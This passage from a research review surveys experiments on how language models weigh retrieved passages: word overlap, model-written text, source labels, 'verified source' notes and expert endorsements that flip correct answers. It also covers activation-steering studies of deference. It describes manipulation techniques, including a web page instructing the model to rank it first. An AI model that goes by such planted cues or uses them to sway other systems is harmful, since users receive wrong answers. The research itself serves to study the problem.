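If a claim has 15 different words and a passage with 150 contains all of them, the score is 15/150 = 0.1. A passage with 60 different words that also contains all 15 scores 15/60 = 0.25, though it matches the claim no better. This length penalty could weaken the correlation, but Hagström and colleagues also found a weak correlation for the share of the claim's words that appear in the passage, which does not penalise length. Shared words were the weaker of the two relevance measures in ConflictingQA too.

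The way DRUID's passages were selected probably weakened the correlation further. A re-ranker, a model that re-sorts search results before the answering model receives them, had chosen the paragraphs it ranked highest. Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025) later tested that re-ranker, made by Cohere, and five others in *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities*. On DRUID, Cohere's top choice agreed with the human labels 68% of the time, but with BM25, a formula that scores shared words and gives rare words more weight, 89% of the time. A re-ranker that favors shared words would let few passages with low overlap into the dataset, and word overlap can't predict much if it hardly varies.

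The two experiments also put the model in different situations. In ConflictingQA, the model sees two competing passages, and a closer match with the question might decide which one it believes. In DRUID, a single passage has to change the answer the model would have given without it, and a few shared words may not be enough.

Finally, an edit can change a page's overlap with the question by much more than ordinary pages differ from each other. Adding the question as a prefix increased the longest run of words the page shared with the question from about 2.4 to 6.9. Few pages repeat a whole question by chance, so adding one can affect which page a model follows even if overlap explains little about its choice between two unedited pages.

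The results are compatible if we conclude only that adding the question to a page can make it more convincing to these models, and that shared words can't predict which existing page a model will believe. Directness fits both datasets better than overlap does, because the single-sentence edit makes a passage more direct and fact-checking articles are direct by design. However, neither group measured directness separately. The two datasets agree on references, and DRUID's result is useful support because its references were on real pages rather than inserted by a model.

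### Passages written by models

Text that a language model writes in reply to a question tends to match that question closely, and some models have strongly preferred such text. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan and colleagues (2024) gave models two passages on the same factual question. One was the top search result from Wikipedia, cut to about 100 words, and the other was a background text of the same length that a model had written for the question. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly from one passage alone and incorrectly from the other alone.

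When the model-written passage was the correct one, GPT-4 answered over 91% of the questions correctly. When the Wikipedia passage was correct, GPT-4 answered only 18% correctly on one set of questions and 19% on another, although it had answered all of these questions correctly when given only the Wikipedia passage.

The obvious suspicion is that a model's own text repeats what the model already believes. To check this, Tan and colleagues selected questions where the model, without any passage, gave a third answer that neither passage supported. GPT-3.5 still followed the generated passage 67.8% of the time and the retrieved one 12.9%. They summarise such results in one number:

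> DiffGR = (share following generated − share following retrieved) / (share following generated + share following retrieved)

The preference score here is (67.8 − 12.9) / (67.8 + 12.9) = 0.68, where 0 means no preference and 1 means the model always followed the generated passage. The check for prior knowledge uses only the printed answer, so the model may still have found the generated answer fairly probable beforehand. Even so, the check makes prior knowledge an unlikely explanation for a gap this wide. The models also preferred passages written by other models, though usually less strongly than their own.

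Tan and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which is that the generated passages are more similar to the question. On one set of questions where the generated passages were wrong, those passages scored 0.37 for word overlap with the question, while the correct Wikipedia passages scored 0.18. The preference for generated passages generally grew as this gap widened. The researchers tried to vary similarity directly, but found it hard to get a model to write a passage that answers the question without resembling it. They also found that more similar passages tended to support their answer more explicitly, while less similar ones required the reader to recognise synonyms or draw an inference. Similarity and explicitness are therefore confounded, as they are in ConflictingQA.

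The other explanation is completeness, which they did test in a controlled comparison of three kinds of generated passage, matched for length and similarity to the question: a text written to fit in about 100 words, a longer text cut off at the end of a sentence, and a longer text cut off at any point. The table gives the preference for each over the Wikipedia passage on one set of questions.

| Generated passage | DiffGR, GPT-3.5 | DiffGR, Llama 2 13B |
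|---|---|---|
| Complete short text | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Longer text, cut at the end of a sentence | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Longer text, cut anywhere | 0.48 | 0.22 |

Cutting a text off before it had finished its point made a large difference, though stopping mid-sentence made almost none. Search systems that split pages into fixed windows routinely cut off human-written text in this way. A complete short text has probably reached its conclusion, so explicitness may also contribute to the effect. The models favoured even the truncated versions, so completeness explains only part of their preference.

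### Machine authorship or a better fit?

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, separated the effect of machine authorship from that of fit to the question. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B paraphrase human-written passages, which changed the style but kept the content and roughly the same fit to the question. When the original and the paraphrase contained the same correct answer, neither model consistently preferred its own paraphrase.

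They then put the right answer in the human passage and a false one in the model's own paraphrase. The models followed the human passage 67% to 81% of the time, almost the reverse of what Tan and colleagues had found. Some of that difference comes from the choice of questions, because Tan and colleagues had kept only those where the wrong passage, read alone, misled the model. Prior knowledge also helped the models choose the true passage. Across pairs of true and false passages, GPT-3.5 chose the true one about 70% of the time, but only 59% of the time on questions it had failed in five unaided attempts. Even so, a model that simply favoured machine-written text would not have followed the human passage so often.

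The preference came back for GPT-3.5 when the models wrote new passages from the question and its answer instead of paraphrasing. GPT-3.5 chose the new passage 86% of the time on one set of questions and 75% on the other. Llama 2 showed no clear preference, choosing it 38% and 57% of the time. These figures come from a sample of only 100 passages. Because both passages gave the same answer, Chen and colleagues had to ask the model which one it had used, and models' answers to that question are unreliable. The comparison still suggests that GPT-3.5 preferred machine-written passages because they fit the question closely, and that machine style alone was not enough.

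Search systems can acquire a similar preference from their training. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) trained the embedding model Contriever separately on human-written and machine-written versions of the same collection. After training on human text, the model strongly favoured human passages (a relative difference of +96.4), and after training on machine text, it favoured machine passages (−49.7). *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that ordinary training on relevance labels can also produce a preference for machine text. Making the machine-written passages longer weakened the preference but didn't remove it. A machine-written page may therefore gain an advantage before any model chooses between answers.

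### Relevant is not the same as useful

*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) tested the effect of the question's words in passages that contained no answer. The experiments inserted either the whole query or its separate words into passages of random words and into real passages unrelated to the query. Some models rated these passages as relevant, although the correct label was always zero. Since there was no answer for the added words to make more explicit, the words themselves caused the errors. Matching words can therefore get a passage past a model that filters search results. The experiments only tested judgments of relevance, so they don't show whether the model would then believe the passage.

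Relevance is also a poor guide to whether a passage improves the answer. *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (2025) found only a small positive correlation between a passage's topical relevance and its usefulness to the answering model, and the correlation shrank as more passages were added to the input. *Less is More for RAG* (2026) tested 2,724 questions with the same model, prompt and search method, varying only which of five candidate passages the model received and in what order. Better relevance scores did not reliably lead to better answers, particularly when the model read several passages at once. A model that relies on relevance to choose between conflicting passages is therefore using a weak indicator of which passage will help it.

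### Newer models

The ten edits were tested on models from 2023, and the most similar later studies tested other things. Naphade followed much of the ConflictingQA method with four newer models, including Qwen3-32B and a version of Gemini 2.5, but varied the number and order of documents instead of their wording. In one experiment, Naphade gave each model either several different documents that opposed its initial answer or paraphrases of a single one. Different documents changed the answer on 63% to 68% of questions, and paraphrases on 70% to 77%. Repeating the same relevant content seemed to work better than adding independent support.

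That comparison may not have been even. Questions in Naphade's dataset have fewer than five documents per side on average, while paraphrases can continue up to the limit of ten. If the different documents ran out first, the paraphrases had more chances to succeed. Consistent with this, when an answer did change, it took 1.3 to 1.5 different documents on average but 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases, so each different document may have been more convincing than each paraphrase.

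Instructions could also change how much relevance counts. With a standard prompt, GPT-4o's top choices in the re-ranking test agreed with BM25 83% of the time and with the human labels 73% of the time. When Hagström, Nie and colleagues adapted the prompt to fact-checking, agreement with BM25 fell to 78% and agreement with the human labels rose to 83%. Wan and colleagues did not mention reliability in their instructions, while *ConflictScore* (2026) instructs the model to look for contradictions between documents and choose the most reliable answer. Repeating the tests of the question prefix and the added references on current models, with both kinds of prompt, would show whether the preference for relevance comes from the models or from the prompts.

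## References, credentials and named institutions

When Wan and colleagues added scientific references to web pages, models did not adopt the pages' answers more often. Yet in several experiments from 2026, a single line crediting a wrong answer to an expert or a "verified source" made models give up many right answers. These results look contradictory partly because "citing an authority" can mean three different things. In the dispute over aspartame, they might be:

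- a reference inside a passage, such as a footnote to a journal article after a sentence about sweetener sales. It shows where one statement came from, and that statement may have no bearing on the question.
- an attribution label, which ties a claim or a whole passage to a source. "According to the health ministry, aspartame is safe" contains one, and so does a passage with the heading "Source: Ministry of Health".
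- the stated rank of an endorser, as in "A senior toxicologist thinks the answer is no". The model learns who picked the answer, but receives no passage and no reason.

### Invented sources on matching tables

Schuster and colleagues tested attribution labels while keeping almost everything else equal. They put a heading above each table of fictional facts to name its source. They invented the sources too, so that no model could have learned associations with them. For example, one table might give Sarah Kim's date of birth and come from the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, while the other gave a different date and came from a newspaper, a private person or a social media account such as @GrantedMortal7505. They used 13 open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

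For each pair, they recorded the probability of answer A with and without the sources, rescaled so that A and B add up to one:

> source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

Suppose a model gives the date in table A a probability of 0.55 when neither table has a source. If that rises to 0.75 when table A comes from the registry and table B from the social media account, the preference for the registry is 0.20. The subtraction removes any prior leaning towards that date or towards the first table. But if a model nearly always picks the same position, adding sources can change the probability only a little. Models with a stronger position bias tended to show weaker source preferences, so the scores may understate the effect of the source.

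Eleven of the 13 models preferred institutions (governments and newspapers) to individuals (private people and social media accounts). Across all models, government ranked first, newspapers second, and private people and social media accounts last. The order stayed the same when the instruction or the answer symbols changed, and when a third option, "Can't be answered", was added. Most models seldom chose that option, even though they had little basis for preferring either table. But repeating the less credible source's table reversed the preference.

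All the models also tended to favour newspapers with a higher circulation and accounts with more followers. To check whether any large number would have the same effect, Schuster and colleagues presented the circulation figures as article ID numbers, and the preference disappeared. Academic titles had much less effect, with most models only slightly preferring a "Prof." or "Dr." to a "Mr." or "Ms." Preferences for women over men and for local newspapers over distant ones were similarly small.

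Having a source can matter more than which source it is. For Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, a government label gave a table an advantage of 29.6 percentage points over one marked "No source available", but only 3.4 points over one attributed to a social media account. The phrase "No source available" may also act as a warning. When Schuster and colleagues removed it, along with the mention of sources in the instruction, almost all models still favoured institutions, but less strongly, and labels naming individuals had mixed effects.

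In 38 of 195 cases, a model's stated preference contradicted its behaviour. Most of these cases came from models that had behaved unusually. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, for example, were the only two that followed young people over old ones, and both reversed this when asked directly who was more credible. In another 139 cases, the stated preference was in the same direction as the behaviour but stronger. Asking models directly therefore produces a more conventional ranking than the one they follow, and hides some of the differences between them.

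### A note from a "verified source"

Kumar and Chopra used trivia questions, each with two possible answers, to test whether a label can override a model's existing knowledge, which fictional facts cannot show. They compared the model's ordinary reply with its reply after a note that read "According to the verified source, the answer is" and named the wrong option. In a separate run, a user made the same wrong claim instead, with the words "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is". The last column of the table gives the rise in wrong answers caused by the user's claim, divided by the rise caused by the source note.

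| Model | Wrong without a note | Flip rate with the source note | User's effect relative to the source's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 25.1% | 44.9% | 0.85 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 22.9% | 65.4% | 0.26 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 18.2% | 82.8% | similar |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 53.2% | 82.9% | 0.75 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 10.0% | 62.9% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 44.7% | below zero |
| Grok-4.20 | 9.4% | 87.5% | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1% | 0.6% | neither had an effect |

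Seven of the eight models abandoned between 45% and 88% of their correct answers. Some of these flips are stronger evidence than others. Without a note, OLMo-3.1 got 53% of the questions wrong, about what random guessing between the two options would give, so many of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses that a small nudge could change. Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4 answered over 90% correctly without a note, so most of the correct answers they abandoned cannot have been lucky guesses. Kumar and Chopra could extract an answer from only about 77% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies, with or without the note, and its figure covers only those.

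The difference between source and user could partly come from wording and placement. The source's note came before the question and expressed no doubt, while the user spoke after the question and was only "pretty sure". Kumar and Chopra therefore also wrote two closely matched versions that quoted the same claim in the same place. One began "The speaker is a verified expert source" and the other "The speaker is the user". Attributing the claim to the expert source still produced more wrong answers, by 20 percentage points for Qwen3.5, 50 for GPT-OSS and 34 for OLMo-3.1.

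With a looser pair, in which the user claimed expertise but was again "pretty sure", the gaps were 35, 87 and 59 points. The closer match left 58% of the gap in all three models, which is surprisingly uniform for models from different developers. A large gap remains when the claim is identical, but it reflects several differences between the speakers, because the speaker in one version is verified, is an expert and is not the user.

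In all five open-weight models, the note "One source suggests the answer might be X, not Y" flipped the fewest answers, and the note citing a verified source flipped the most. The order of the two wordings in between varied across models. The weakest note cites a vaguer source than the strongest and also expresses doubt about the answer, but Gemma 4's results suggest that the source matters in its own right. Gemma 4 gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time after the doubtful note, 21% after a note that the answer was "strongly suggested", and 66% after a note that mentioned a verified source.

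The word "verified" may explain much of this, because it implies that someone has checked the claim, which a name or job title does not. A model that accepts the word at face value makes a different mistake from one that defers to rank.

### Rank, numbers and stated reliability

To isolate the effect of rank, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (*Who Endorsed It?*, 2026) added one line to exam questions in algebra, law and medicine, giving the answer that a person of a stated rank thought was right. Each subject had four ranks, which in medicine were first-year student, third-year student, chief resident and board-certified physician. The researchers tested 11 open-weight models, each with at most 32 billion parameters.

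Endorsements from higher-ranked people generally had more influence, whether the endorsed answer was right or wrong. A small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly on its own. Its accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer and by 35.6 points when a physician did. The physician's wrong endorsement also made the model more confident, as measured by how concentrated its answer probabilities were.

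A correct endorsement raised accuracy by 38.1 points when it came from the physician, but lowered it by 12.7 when it came from the first-year student. A junior endorser's support apparently counted against the right answer, so rank changed the direction of the endorsement's effect as well as its size.

Other results are harder to attribute to the endorser. On the algebra questions, Qwen2.5 14B became more accurate after wrong endorsements, by 18.5 points with a high-school student as the endorser and 11.4 with a professor. Endorsing a wrong answer should not help, so the extra line probably changed how the model chose among the answer letters, whoever the endorser was. Comparing two ranks of endorser is therefore more informative than comparing an endorsement with none, because it cancels out this effect.

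Ravikiran and Vohra compared different kinds of endorsers on multiple-choice exam questions in English and four Indian languages. They added a line to each question in which an endorser backed a wrong option, and kept that option the same for every endorser. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that switched to it.

| Model | A subject expert | Most people | A student | Another AI assistant |
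|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 12.9% | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 9.1% | 14.5% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 9.1% | 7.4% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 37.0% | 20.4% | 34.7% | 18.1% |

The expert had the most influence on every model. Across all models and languages, the expert's line changed 41.1% of the correct answers, and the majority's changed 12.5%. The expert's effect is not explained by the extra sentence alone, because accuracy was 49.9% with the filler sentence "This question was selected from an evaluation set" and 49.2% with no addition, but fell to 30.0% with the expert's wrong answer. The smallest figures in the table are less certain because they may include changes unrelated to the endorser.

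The student's results are also hard to compare with the others. The English template has the student "guess" an option, while the expert, the majority and the AI assistant all "chose" one. A low figure for the student may therefore reflect the verb rather than the source. The contrast between the expert and the majority is the most reliable because they share a verb, though each is represented by only one sentence.

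When the expert picked the right option, accuracy rose to 84.9%. Ravikiran and Vohra also described the endorser as "a source that is correct N% of the time" and set N to 20, 50 or 90. Gemma switched to the wrong option in 1.3%, 8.8% and 58.6% of cases respectively, and Claude in 2.6%, 2.1% and 20.3%. The stated accuracy made little difference to GPT-5.4 (7.4%, 7.0% and 9.6%) or Qwen (27.3%, 28.2% and 25.9%).

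A short calculation shows when a switch would make sense. Suppose the model is right with probability a and the source with probability s, their errors are independent, and each spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. If they disagree, then

> odds of the model's answer against the source's = [a / (1 − a)] ÷ [s / (1 − s)]

GPT-5.4 answered 46% of the questions correctly on its own. If a source with s = 0.9 disagrees with it, the odds in favour of its own answer are 0.85 ÷ 9, or about 1 to 11, so it should switch. The odds rise to 0.85 ÷ 0.25, or about 3.4 to 1, if the source has s = 0.2, so it should then keep its answer. Whether to switch also depends on the question. If GPT-5.4 assigned its answer a 95% probability, the odds would be about 2 to 1 in its favour even against the source with s = 0.9.

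Gemma's behaviour follows this logic most closely, if the stated percentage is true. GPT-5.4 may have discounted the percentage because it could not check it, or may have failed to use it.

### Authority and the quality of the evidence

Outside such experiments, well-known institutions often publish stronger studies than anonymous users do, so it is hard to tell whether a model is following the name or the evidence. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, varied the two separately. They used 12 health claims, some clearly false, some overstated, and some reasonable but worded too absolutely. Each of four models first rated its agreement with a claim on a seven-point scale, then wrote a statement contradicting its own view. The researchers returned this statement to the model with one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and one of four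 kinds of study, from a small pilot to a randomised trial at several sites. This made 16 combinations. Their measure is

> trust elasticity = points moved towards the contradicting statement ÷ (authority level × evidence level)

The authority and evidence levels both run from 1 to 4. A two-point move scores 2 if a Reddit user's pilot study caused it, but 2/16 = 0.125 if a large World Health Organization trial did. The average therefore depends heavily on how a model responds to the weakest combinations of source and study. It also cannot show whether authority or evidence mattered more, because a famous source with a poor study has the same divisor as an obscure source with a good one.

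For clearly false claims, average scores ranged from 0.02 for Qwen3.5 to 0.26 for Llama 3.3. A model that moved by exactly one point on the seven-point scale in all 16 combinations would average only 0.27, so Llama's score corresponds to roughly one point. Qi and Lerman describe these averages as close to zero, which understates Llama's movement. On the claims with absolute wording, Llama scored 0.73, or about 2.7 points by the same calculation.

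When the evidence was weak, a more authoritative source was enough on its own to move the models further, so a famous name partly made up for a poor study. But the experiment did not test whether models can judge evidence, because the words "randomised trial" came with no data and were in effect another label. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested how models handle fabricated statistics. When models judged the methodology in isolation, they identified fabricated statistics 76% to 100% of the time. But when they combined several sources into an estimate, they produced similar numbers whether the statistics were fabricated or valid. A model may therefore recognise fabricated evidence when asked to judge it, yet still be influenced by it when forming an answer.

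### Why labels work where references failed

One possible explanation is that the label directly endorses the answer. Kumar and Chopra's note contains the words "the answer is", while the references in Wan and colleagues' edit did not have to support the page's answer. Adding a sentence with the answer raised win rates in that study even without a citation, so stating the answer may account for part of the note's effect. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Ravikiran and Vohra's lines all named the same option, yet the expert line changed more than three times as many answers as the majority line. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, the headings did not mention the answer and both tables stated their own date of birth equally plainly, but the label still affected the model's choice.

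The distance between a source and its claim may also matter. The note puts the source and the answer in one short sentence, whereas a reference may be hundreds of words from the relevant sentence. The two do not have to be adjacent, since Schuster and colleagues' headings stood above whole tables, but those tables had only about a dozen rows. When Kumar and Chopra moved their cue from after the answer options to before the question, the gap between source and user changed by only one or two points. This shows that the gap does not depend on the distance to the question. But the source and its claim moved together, so the result does not show how far apart they can be before the source loses its effect.

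A third possibility is that the note seems to come from whoever runs the system, because it is not part of any document. Kumar and Chopra also put the same attribution in the system message, where an operator normally gives the model its standing instructions, and in a block marked as a retrieved document. The table shows how often four models then gave the wrong answer.

| Model | Inserted note | System message | Retrieved document |
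|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 84.9% | 26.8% | 41.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 98.4% | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 89.1% | 60.9% | 56.5% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 82.7% | 42.9% | 64.0% |

The system message had less effect than the inserted note in all four models, and less than the retrieved document in two. This is evidence against the system's authority being the cause, because the system message should then have had the largest effect. The figures may include questions that the models would have missed anyway, so the differences between columns are more informative than the absolute values. Those differences suggest that tests with inserted notes exaggerate how strongly the same label would work inside a web page, which is the only place page authors could put it.

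The experiments also differ in what the label competes with. Two real web pages on aspartame differ in arguments, length, detail and match with the question, so adding a few references may be too small a change to affect which page the model favors. Schuster and colleagues' tables are identical except for one fact and the heading, so even a weak preference can be detected. Their measure also registers shifts that would rarely change a printed answer, such as Gemma 3 4B's difference of 3.4 percentage points between a government office and a social media account. Kumar and Chopra's trivia test had no opposing passage, so the label competed only with the model's prior knowledge.

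The findings are therefore compatible. A label can influence a model without stating the answer, including when it appears inside a retrieved document. References not tied to the disputed claim have not shown a similar effect. The data cannot show how much of the verified note's strength comes from naming a source, from stating the answer, and from combining the two. One test would be to take a web page that says aspartame is safe and mention the health ministry either in a footnote or in the sentence that gives the answer, with the rest unchanged.

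A model could also respond to a citation without checking whether it is genuine. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) introduces a benchmark to study this, with 220,564 prompts that combine true and false claims with true and false citations in general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Every combination appears equally often, so researchers can measure the effect of a false citation on a true claim separately from the effect of a false claim.

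### Do newer or reasoning models resist?

Newer models are not reliably harder to mislead. OLMo-3.1 had almost the same flip rate as OLMo-2, though its many guesses make the comparison rough, and Grok-4.20 had the highest flip rate of all eight models. GPT-5.4 changed 44.7% of its correct trivia answers in response to the verified source, but only 17.0% of its correct exam answers in response to the subject expert. The exam questions were much harder for it, so those answers should have been easier to overturn. The stronger wording of the trivia note or the choice between just two options could explain why the opposite happened, so neither figure is a general measure of how far GPT-5.4 defers to authority.

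Authority also affects newer models in more ordinary requests. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), users asked seven models, including GPT-5.5, for study resources or academic papers about a false statement. The models objected less often when users attributed the statement to a textbook than to a friend, even though the users had not asked whether it was true and no one had described the textbook as verified.

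It is unclear whether reasoning makes models less susceptible to endorsements. Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as others, but they took each answer directly from the probabilities of the letters A to D, without letting the model write out any reasoning. Their test therefore measures how such models answer when they have to do so at once. One of the reasoning models, Qwen3 4B Thinking, scored between 23% and 26% on the four sets of questions without an endorsement, about what guessing among four letters would give. Ravikiran and Vohra also switched off extended reasoning where they could, so their results do not settle the question either.

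Gemini 3.1 Pro is the clearest exception, with a flip rate of 0.6% on questions where most other models changed their answers. It got about 97% of them right without help, so correct notes could barely improve its score. The low flip rate could mean that it compares a source's claim with what it learned in training, or that it ignores such notes altogether. If it ignores them, it might also ignore a reliable source on a question it could not answer alone.

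## What changes inside a model when a source is named

A claim credited to a verified source changes more answers than the same claim credited to a user. The answers alone can't show whether the model processes the two attributions differently or whether both trigger the same general tendency to agree, with the verified source triggering it more strongly. Researchers can investigate this in open-weight models by reading and changing the values the model computes between input and output.

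### Activations and directions

A language model processes text in a stack of layers (24 in GPT-OSS 20B, 64 in Qwen3.5 27B). It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds to those numbers. The list for one token after one layer is called an activation.

No single number in the list means "a source supports this answer". But naming a source may shift the whole list in a consistent way. To find that shift, researchers run many prompts with and without a source, average the activations in each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to a length of one. This gives a direction v:

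> v = (average with a source − average without) / length of that difference

They can then change an activation h while the model is running, either by adding the direction or by removing it:

> adding: h′ = h + αv
>
> removing: h′ = h − α(h · v)v

Here h · v is the dot product, which measures how far h extends along v, and α sets the strength. Removing the direction is also called projecting it out.

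Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (4, 6) for prompts with a source and (1, 2) for prompts without one. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (3, 4)/5 = (0.6, 0.8). Adding 5v to (1, 2) gives (4, 6), the average with a source. For a prompt with h = (5, 5), h · v = 3 + 4 = 7. Full removal (α = 1) therefore subtracts 7v, giving (5, 5) − (4.2, 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v.

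Removing the component along v deletes more than the effect of naming a source, because the average without a source, (1, 2), already has a component of 2.2 along v. If the model uses this direction for anything else, it loses that too.

### Adding and removing a source

Kumar and Chopra fitted an authority direction by averaging the activation shifts caused by notes from a "verified source", half of them endorsing the right answer and half the wrong one. They then added this direction to the models' activations on trivia questions that came with no note. At the most effective setting for each model, OLMo-3.1 switched away from 58.8% of its correct answers, GPT-OSS 32.7%, OLMo-2 19.0% and Qwen3.5 16.1%. Random directions changed the results by only one or two percentage points, so disturbing the activations does not by itself explain the effect.

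It is less clear that the models were behaving as if a source had contradicted them. The authority direction should carry little information about which option a source endorses, because it averages over endorsements of right and wrong options. Each question had only two options, so a model could have moved toward the wrong one just by becoming less confident in the right one.

Removing the authority direction can restore a correct answer. Qwen3.5 correctly gave green as the third colour of the Hungarian flag, but switched to blue when a note attributed blue to a verified source. With the direction removed, it answered green again, even though the note was still there.

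Kumar and Chopra compared sources with users by fitting a separate direction to each, using only prompts that endorsed a wrong answer. The table shows how many percentage points the share of wrong answers changed when they removed one direction at a time.

| Model | Source direction removed, source's claim | Source direction removed, user's claim | User direction removed, source's claim | User direction removed, user's claim |
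|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | −69.6 | −16.8 | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −77.5 | +8.4 | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | −64.3 | −37.2 | 0.0 | −33.8 |
| OLMo-2 32B | −65.9 | −46.5 | −2.3 | 0.0 |

In the first three models, removing the source direction mainly reduced agreement with sources, and removing the user direction mainly reduced agreement with users. The separation was incomplete in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users about as much as removing the user direction did.

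OLMo-2 is an exception because the effect of its source direction can't be distinguished from a change in the model's general role. As a control, Kumar and Chopra also fitted an assistant direction, the difference between a model's activations in its normal assistant role and while playing other characters. Removing this direction changed the first three models' results by less than three points, but it cut OLMo-2's agreement with sources by 70.1 points.

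Gemma-4 is a different kind of exception. Adding the authority direction to its activations changed 10.6% of correct answers in one run but only 1.7% in a repeat, and removing the direction had little effect. Its activations still moved further along the direction as the note's wording became more authoritative. A direction can therefore track how authoritative a source sounds without controlling whether the model follows it.

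### Two directions that nearly coincide

The source and user directions are almost parallel, with cosines between 0.90 and 0.995 (a cosine of 1 means the same direction). In GPT-OSS, where the cosine is 0.995, removing the user direction should leave √(1 − 0.995²), or about 10%, of the source direction's length. But agreement with sources fell by only 9.4 points, so the remaining 10% seems enough to sustain most of the effect.

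Kumar and Chopra suggest that the two directions share a large component, which registers that someone has endorsed an answer, and differ in a small component that depends on who it was. They tested the small component with a second method, the attribution patch. Let s be the average shift caused by a source's claim and u the shift caused by a user's. The patch takes the difference between them and removes whatever lies along their average:

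> m = (s + u)/2
>
> d = (s − u) − the part of (s − u) that lies along m

For example, if s = (5, 1) and u = (3, −1), then m = (4, 0) and s − u = (2, 2). Subtracting the part of (2, 2) that lies along m, which is (2, 0), leaves d = (0, 2). They then scaled d to length one and added or subtracted it at every token of the sentences naming the speaker and quoting the claim, without changing the text.

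Moving the activations from "source" towards "user" reduced agreement with the source by 11.0 points in Qwen3.5, 30.5 in GPT-OSS and 19.4 in OLMo-3.1. This closed 55% to 61% of the gap between source and user. Moving them the other way increased agreement with the user by similar amounts. These results are stronger evidence than the removals because the researchers fixed the layer and strength before testing 512 new questions, whereas they chose the removal settings because those produced large effects. But only the source was called a "verified expert", so the effect may partly come from those words.

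Some evidence also supports the shared component. When Kumar and Chopra added the authority direction during conversations in which a user kept repeating a false assumption, GPT-OSS accepted it 91% of the time instead of 39%, and Qwen3.5 accepted it 63% of the time instead of 45%. The changes in the other three models were too small to distinguish from chance. In one published example, GPT-OSS accepted the false assumption and then got stuck in loops, so some of the increase may come from damage to the model.

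Deference to sources and agreement with users are therefore partly separable in three of these models. This suggests that training a model not to agree with users may not stop it from deferring to a misleading source, though none of these experiments involved training a model. A user's claimed expertise may also affect models differently from a third party's rank. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that users' wrong opinions swayed models regardless of the expertise the users claimed, and that the models did not represent that expertise internally.

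### The heads that choose an answer

Directions show that an activation has changed, but not how that change affects the answer. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) traced part of this process in four small models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen families. It studied attention heads, which copy information from one token to another. A head gives each earlier token a weight, which determines how much it copies from that token.

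The models answered four-option factual questions. A user argued for a wrong option, appealing to logic, credibility or emotion, before listing all four. The models were instructed to put factual accuracy ahead of agreeing with the user, but the arguments still overturned between 34% and 63% of their correct answers.

To find the heads responsible, Sun and colleagues ran each question with the argument and with a neutral sentence in its place. They then repeated the run with the argument, replacing one head's output with its output from the neutral run. In cases where the argument had clearly succeeded, replacing the output of head 24 in layer 17 of Llama 3 8B raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 47 points. The next most effective head raised it by an average of 12.

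Replacing the head's attention weights, but not the information it copies, still raised the probability by 42 points. The argument therefore worked mainly by changing which option the head attended to. The head copies that option and does not evaluate the evidence itself. Earlier heads read key words in the argument and change a feature of each option that guides this head's attention.

To test whether the head simply picks up a name repeated in the argument, the researchers replaced names with descriptions, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus. In Llama, the share of correct answers overturned fell from 47% to 34%, so repeating the name helped, but the same head still had the largest effect.

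These arguments came from a user, but a second task put the persuasive text inside a retrieved web page. The model had to choose the best of four pages for a search query, and one page ended with an instruction to rank it above the others. The same head had the largest effect in Llama, and the corresponding heads ranked first or second in the Gemma and OLMo models. However, the instruction offers no evidence, so the task tests whether the model follows orders more than whether it believes a claim. Neither task shows that a long article with arguments and named experts would persuade a model through the same heads.

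Both tasks also give the model a list of options, which an ordinary question does not. Heads may also change roles in other settings. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites earlier work in which heads that favoured the passage and heads that favoured prior knowledge could switch roles when the conflict changed slightly.

### Is there a general direction for trust?

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, studied three models answering four-option medical questions and found no single activation direction that reproduced the effect of a physician's endorsement across questions. For each question, they measured how a physician's endorsement of a wrong answer shifted the model's activations, then added that shift to its activations on the same question without the endorsement. This reproduced 63% to 82% of the changed answers. Adding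 the average shift across all questions reproduced at most 7%, no better than a random direction.

This may be partly because each question's shift contains the letter the physician endorsed, and averaging over different letters cancels that information. But this can't explain a second result. Joswin and colleagues also took the difference between a physician's and a first-year student's endorsement and added it to prompts where a less senior person had already endorsed the same wrong letter. Adding the difference for that question made the model defer more, but adding the average difference had almost no effect.

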